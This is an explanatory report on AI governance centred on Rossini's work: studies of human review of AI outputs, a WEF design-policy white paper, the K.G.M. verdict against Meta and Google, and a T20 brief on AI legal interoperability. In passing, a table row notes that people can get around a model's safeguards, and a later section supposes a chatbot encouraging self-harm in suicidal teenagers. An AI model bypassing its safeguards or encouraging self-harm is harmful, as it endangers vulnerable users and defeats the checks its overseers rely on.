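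In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied AI agents in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that reviewers need to be able to understand the system, see what it is doing, control it and step in early enough. Reviewers who can't do this become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures that others caused. Passi and Singh still consider human oversight necessary, but they want the companies that build AI and the organizations that use it to share the work, for instance by keeping records of incidents and giving reviewers time and training.

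Defenders of human oversight can point to good results from professionals. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for reviewing debt cases that courts may decide without hearing from the debtor. Reviewers who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took over 25% less time. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) cites a study of more than 32,000 medical scans, in which radiologists overrode the AI in about 2% of cases and were right nearly nine times in ten when they did. That is a strong record, but it leaves out cases in which the radiologists agreed with the AI and both were wrong.

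A trial with pathologists needs to be read with similar care. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting a wrong AI answer harmed the pathologists' accuracy in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong only 120 times, so this harm occurred in about 10% of the cases where it could have. The pathologists still resisted most of the errors, but the 0.2% figure is low in large part because the AI was rarely wrong.

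Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Defenders often compare people using AI with people working alone, while critics look at whether people catch the AI's errors. Both sides can be right. In the caseworker experiment, chatbots raised average scores, but wrong suggestions lowered them. A better average is enough for YMCA flyers. A food bank would need to know how often its own staff miss a serious error before trusting their review to protect a pantry's food supply.

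GovInsider recommends testing whether reviewers catch realistic failures under their normal working conditions. The food bank could put a few known mistakes into draft reports and count how many the supervisor finds. It would learn more about its own oversight this way than from most published research, because controlled studies mostly use artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out.

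### Has anyone evaluated the programs?

There is no known evaluation of Ignition, the Belchertown workshop, AI for the Commonwealth or Data Science for the Common Good. The public evidence is mostly participation numbers, project descriptions and favorable comments. One student on the YMCA project said the organization's representatives "seemed to be very happy", which is encouraging but doesn't measure time saved or errors caught. Ignition's participants were due to present in September what they had built and learned, but no results are known to be public.

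Programs like these can be evaluated. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomized trial and a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles. The trial, which is probably the one by Gosciak and colleagues, found that the chatbot raised accuracy by 40% on average. Caseworkers in the pilot tended to use the chatbot less over time, which a single test couldn't have shown. The center behind Ignition knows about this pattern, since UMass Amherst's *AI Enablement for Organizations* notes that many people try a new AI tool once and then drop it. The center could start its evaluation by asking the participating organizations, some months after the program, which tools they still use and who checks the output.

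## Rossini's views on AI governance and the technologist's part in it

By the time a food bank supervisor reviews an AI system's report, other people have designed the system, and lawmakers and courts have decided whether its maker must pay for any harm. Rossini's policy writing is mostly about these earlier decisions. Its main arguments appear in an article she wrote alone on a lawsuit against Meta and Google, and in two works she co-wrote, a white paper on technology design and a policy brief on making countries' AI rules compatible.

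### Building public values into design

Rossini was one of 20 members of the council behind the World Economic Forum's *Technology Policy* (2024), a white paper subtitled "Responsible Design for a Flourishing World". UMass Amherst (2024) mistakenly announced it as "Technology Design". The council also included government officials from Estonia, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates, and employees of IBM and Deloitte. The white paper doesn't identify who wrote which part, so its views belong to the council as a whole. In the university's announcement, Rossini called it a privilege to "negotiate with" the other members and described the report's focus as "aligning innovation to the public interest".

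The council argues that technology changes so fast that some policies are obsolete before governments finish writing them. Regulators who act early know too little about a product to regulate it well, but if they wait until they understand it, they may be too late to change much. This is called the Collingridge dilemma. The council concludes that engineers should build in principles such as privacy and accountability while they are still designing a product, and that governments should give them reasons to do so.

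Facial recognition shows the appeal of testing early. The council cites a US government study of more than 100 facial recognition algorithms that found they falsely identified African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times more often than white faces. A developer who tests for this disparity before release can fix the system or decide not to sell it. Once the police are using it, the error may be discovered only after they have stopped the wrong person.

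The council offers eight "guideposts" for policy. Governments should encourage innovation, protect consumers, preserve competition and guard national security. They should also make their policies work alongside other countries', concentrate on the biggest risks, build principles in by design, and rely on evidence. These are broad enough that few people would object to any of them. The recommendations are more specific, and the council lists the obstacles it expects:

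| Recommendation | Expected obstacles |
|---|---|
| Require disclosure when people are dealing with generative AI or its output | People can get around a model's safeguards or build tools that ignore the rule |
| Develop a code of ethics for computer science, so that students learn safety as a basic part of design | The industry may not adopt it or agree on common standards |
| Assess a technology's effects on people as well as on the environment | Data may be missing, and people's experiences and values are hard to measure |
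| Encourage experts to move between sectors | Confidentiality agreements restrict what they can share |
| Keep consulting people after a policy takes effect | This takes resources, and governments may have no way to act on the feedback |

Designing for public values is difficult because designers are supposed to prevent a product's harms when they know least about them. Two of the guideposts conflict here, since building principles in by design means acting early, while relying on evidence often means waiting. The council admits that decisions about the risks of AI models will be "under-informed" until the science of testing the models matures.

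Its answer is "agile governance", in which governments try out rules, consult the people affected and revise them. This works fairly well for software that a company can update quickly, but less well when the damage is permanent, such as when a company has already sold people's face scans. Agile governance also depends on the continued consultation in the last row of the table, which the council expects governments to struggle with.

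The council is less convincing on who gets to choose the values. It wants governments, companies and citizens to work out policy together, and one of its case studies is a Japanese law that keeps state involvement in digital platforms to a minimum. Under that law, Google worked with industry associations and government agencies on rules for online crane games, and developers of the games helped create a system to certify them. The case study mentions no consumer group. The council warns that such laws risk "regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control its regulator, but it doesn't repeat the warning when it recommends a "revolving-door employment policy", although regulators who hope to work for a company have a reason to go easy on it.

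The council also concedes that strict safety rules could mean fewer experiments with new technology. It suggests that governments could sometimes use clear labels instead, explaining what a product can do and where it is risky. Labels would help someone choosing a phone app, but not someone applying for welfare benefits, who has to accept whatever software the city bought.

### Holding companies responsible for harmful design

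Companies are more likely to design carefully if careless design costs them money. One way to impose that cost is product liability, a maker's legal responsibility for harm from a defective or negligently designed product. In *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube addictive in lawsuit poised to reshape social media* (2026), Rossini explains how a young woman used product liability against Meta and Google. The article first appeared in The Conversation on March 6, and Rossini updated it after the verdict.

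The main obstacle to such lawsuits has been Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. If someone posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can usually sue the person who wrote it but not Facebook. For decades, companies used this law to get cases over social media harms dismissed early.

The plaintiff, known by her initials K.G.M., started using YouTube at about age 6 and joined Instagram at 9. She alleged that the platforms had addicted her, and that the addiction fueled depression, anxiety, a distorted view of her body and suicidal thoughts. She blamed features that the companies had designed, including recommendation algorithms, which choose what a user sees next, and infinite scroll, which removes the stopping point at the bottom of a page. Section 230 would probably have blocked her claims if she had blamed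 particular posts instead.

Her case, as Rossini explains it, runs roughly as follows:

1. A maker must take reasonable care to design a product so that it doesn't cause foreseeable harm.
2. Features such as infinite scroll are the company's own design decisions rather than its users' speech.
3. Meta could foresee the harm, because its own researchers had raised concerns about Instagram's effects on teenagers' body image and mental health.
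4. The company can therefore be liable if it kept the design and a user suffered that kind of harm.

The third step requires only that a reasonable designer would have expected this general kind of injury, not that Meta foresaw what would happen to K.G.M. in particular. Some of the evidence came from the Facebook Papers, internal documents leaked in 2021. The court also saw messages in which Meta employees compared the platform's effects to gambling and pushing drugs. Rossini compares the case to the tobacco lawsuits of the 1990s, which succeeded because plaintiffs proved that companies had hidden what they knew.

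The second step is the easiest to attack. Infinite scroll would addict nobody if the posts were dull, so the harm seems to depend on the content. Choosing which posts to show people also looks a lot like what a publisher does. In November 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl considered the features separately and held that Section 230 might protect those related to publishing content, but might not protect others, such as the timing of notifications or the lack of meaningful parental controls. This distinction is sensible, because a notification at 2 a.m. can wake a child whatever the post is about. Recommendation algorithms are a harder case, because their only function is to select among other people's posts.

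Courts also disagree about whether a platform is a product, because the doctrine developed around physical goods. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* makes a strong case for treating platforms as products, but notes that only some courts have done so.

The science is also unsettled. Rossini acknowledges that the main US manual of psychiatric disorders doesn't list social media addiction, and that large studies find only small average links between social media use and lower well-being. She replies that averages can hide severe harm to some users, particularly girls aged 12 to 15, and that the legal question is whether the companies should have taken such users into account. Her reply answers the foreseeability question, but a plaintiff must still show that the design caused her own injuries, and evidence about averages can't settle that for either side.

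On March 25, 2026, the jury found that Meta and Google knew their platforms were dangerous, or likely to be, when minors used them, and failed to warn adequately. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% and Google for 30%. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found in a separate case that Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health.

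The money is trivial for companies of this size, but the court chose K.G.M.'s case as a test for others involving about 1,600 plaintiffs. If each received $6 million, the total would be $9.6 billion. That is a crude estimate, because their injuries and evidence differ, but it shows that the companies have reason to fight. Meta disagreed with the verdict and was considering its legal options when Rossini updated her article. An appeal court's ruling on the legal theory would matter more than the verdict, since a jury's decision in one case doesn't bind other courts.

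Rossini expects the lawsuit over Instagram's addictiveness to have a "powerful domino effect" in the United States and abroad. In the original version of her article, *How Instagram addictiveness lawsuit could reshape social media*, she expected this "whatever the outcome". That claim was too strong, because a win for the companies would have given them an argument against changing anything. In a disclosure attached to that version, she says she worked on Facebook's connectivity policy team from 2016 to 2018. Experts at the Australian university RMIT also expect the case to matter. In *Will a landmark US social media addiction case trigger platform redesign?*, RMIT's Dana McKay likens it to the pressure that led to cleaner cars and warnings on alcohol.

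### Would the same argument apply to AI products?

In the article, Rossini discusses AI only as platforms use it to recommend posts. She doesn't extend the argument to chatbots or other generative AI. Applying it more widely is an inference from her reasoning, though a fairly natural one.

A case against a chatbot company could be easier to bring in one respect, because the company's own model writes the answers and the company would have more trouble describing them as someone else's posts. Proving a bad design decision could be harder, though. Nobody at an AI company decides on each answer a chatbot gives the way someone at a social media company decided to add autoplay, and training can produce behavior that the engineers never wanted. A plaintiff would probably have to point to a broader choice, such as rewarding the model for keeping people in conversation or releasing it without testing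 how it responds to suicidal teenagers. Rossini's point about general kinds of harm would help the plaintiff, because a company could foresee that a chatbot might encourage self-harm without foreseeing the exact words.

Lawsuits also come only after someone has been hurt. Brazil has taken a different approach to children's safety online. Its law, which took effect on March 17, 2026, during the Los Angeles trial, requires age verification and parental controls, bans advertising based on children's behavior, and carries large fines. Rossini discussed the law in an article with Rafael Zanatta for the Brazilian publication JOTA, and talked about the trial on the Brazilian news podcast O Assunto, according to UMass Amherst. Rules like these can protect children before they are harmed, but legislators have to guess which features are dangerous, while a court can use the company's internal documents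 to examine the feature that hurt a particular child.

### Making countries' AI rules work together

A company that sells AI in both Brazil and the United States has to deal with two sets of rules. Rossini and J. Carlos Lara of the Chilean digital rights group Derechos Digitales address this problem in *Enhancing Legal And Jurisdictional Interoperability For Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 policy brief for the T20, the network of think tanks and academics that advises the G20. They argue for legal interoperability, the ability of different countries' laws to work together without being identical. Rossini has disclosed that she sits on the advisory board of Derechos Digitales.

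Lara and Rossini argue that conflicting AI rules make it harder for companies and researchers to work across borders. They also argue that poorer countries could lose out because these countries often have fewer resources and less expertise to regulate AI. They think international standards could help if countries based them on human rights and adapted them to local needs. They want the G20 to lead this work because it includes both rich countries and emerging economies.

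T20 Brasil published their brief, which contains six recommendations for the G20. The G20 should set up a multi-year task force to plan a global framework, and support regulation that can adapt to new risks. Its members should develop common standards on matters such as privacy, transparency and liability, while respecting human rights and national democratic decisions. The G20 should also help developing countries build expertise, and give groups such as Indigenous peoples, women and young people a real part in making policy.

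The most concrete tool they propose is a *mutual recognition agreement*, in which countries accept each other's rules as equivalent or compatible. For example, if Chile and Brazil both required tests for bias in hiring software, such an agreement might let a Chilean company use its test results from home to sell the software in Brazil, instead of paying for a second round of tests. The United States and Singapore already used a more modest method in 2023, when they compared their AI risk frameworks item by item so that a company following one could see how it related to the other.

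Critics can reasonably ask who benefits from common rules, which could help multinational companies while making it harder for a country to choose its own approach. Mutual recognition adds the danger that companies could get approval in the most lenient country and then sell everywhere else. Lara and Rossini acknowledge that civil society groups worry more about laws failing to protect people's rights than about differences between them.

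Lara and Rossini reply that any common framework should be based on international human rights, and that cooperation must not undermine national rules or promote weak standards. This is the right principle, but they don't explain what should happen when a country's own rule is stricter than the common one. Suppose Brazil required a person to review every automated refusal of benefits and its partners didn't. If Brazil had to accept foreign software that lacked this review, its citizens would lose that protection. A better agreement would set minimum standards and let each country add to them.

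The brief's definition of legal interoperability adds to the uncertainty because it refers to the "harmonization" of legal frameworks and to rules that are "aligned" across countries, which sounds closer to uniformity than the rest of the brief does. The World Economic Forum council is clearer on this point in discussing transfers of personal data, for which it wants systems that are "interoperable, not identical".

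Other groups made a similar case during Brazil's G20 presidency. The São Luís Declaration, a joint statement by the T20 and groups representing civil society, labor and women, called for AI governance that is based on rights and works across borders, according to the Brazilian think tank CEBRI. The similarity doesn't show that Lara and Rossini's brief influenced the declaration.

Rossini coauthored two other T20 briefs in 2024, according to UMass Amherst (2024). With Rafael Escalona Reynoso and Mariam Chaduneli, she urged countries to collect better and more compatible data for policymaking. With Giovana Carneiro and Thiago Guimarães Moraes, she recommended *regulatory sandboxes*, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. Sandboxes would give regulators some of the early evidence required for the white paper's approach to design.

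Rossini was chosen to co-lead the T20's 2025 task force on digital transformation when South Africa took over the G20 presidency. According to UMass Amherst, the task force's subjects included internet connectivity, digital government and digital public infrastructure. The university's announcement came before the work, so it doesn't cover what she or the task force achieved.

### What would public interest technologists do?

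Rossini doesn't directly describe the role of public interest technologists in AI governance in the white paper, the trial article or the brief with Lara. UMass Amherst connects the trial article to responsible design, which it calls a core concern of public interest technology, but the article mentions the field only in her job title. Her July 2026 remarks about human oversight concerned nonprofits rather than technologists. She may have said more since then, as a photograph filed in November 2026 on her Just Security author page suggests a recent article.

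Her work implies several roles for technologists, although these are inferences rather than her own statements. The white paper's approach needs engineers who can turn a principle such as privacy into a decision about what data a product stores. The council hopes that a code of ethics will help, and points to the one that the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, adopted in 2018. It compares such codes with those in medicine. But programmers, unlike doctors, don't need a license that they could lose for breaking the rules. If an engineer refuses to build something harmful, a colleague may build it instead.

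The T20 brief implies a role for people who understand both law and technology. Someone has to work out whether a bias test in Chile measures the same thing as one in Brazil, and a lawyer who compares only the wording of the two rules could easily get this wrong. Regulators in poorer countries need this expertise most, but they often can't match AI companies' salaries. Training programs would help less if their graduates left for those companies.

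The trial suggests a role for researchers inside companies. Meta's researchers raised concerns about teenagers, and their work later helped K.G.M. show that the harm was foreseeable. Product liability could give such researchers more influence, because a manager who ignores a written warning may be creating evidence for a future plaintiff. It could also weaken their influence if companies decide it is safer not to study harm at all. By Rossini's account of the law, a company is still responsible for what a reasonable designer would have foreseen, even if it avoided finding out. But without internal research, a plaintiff would have to prove that the harm was foreseeable with outside experts, who rarely have access to the company's data.
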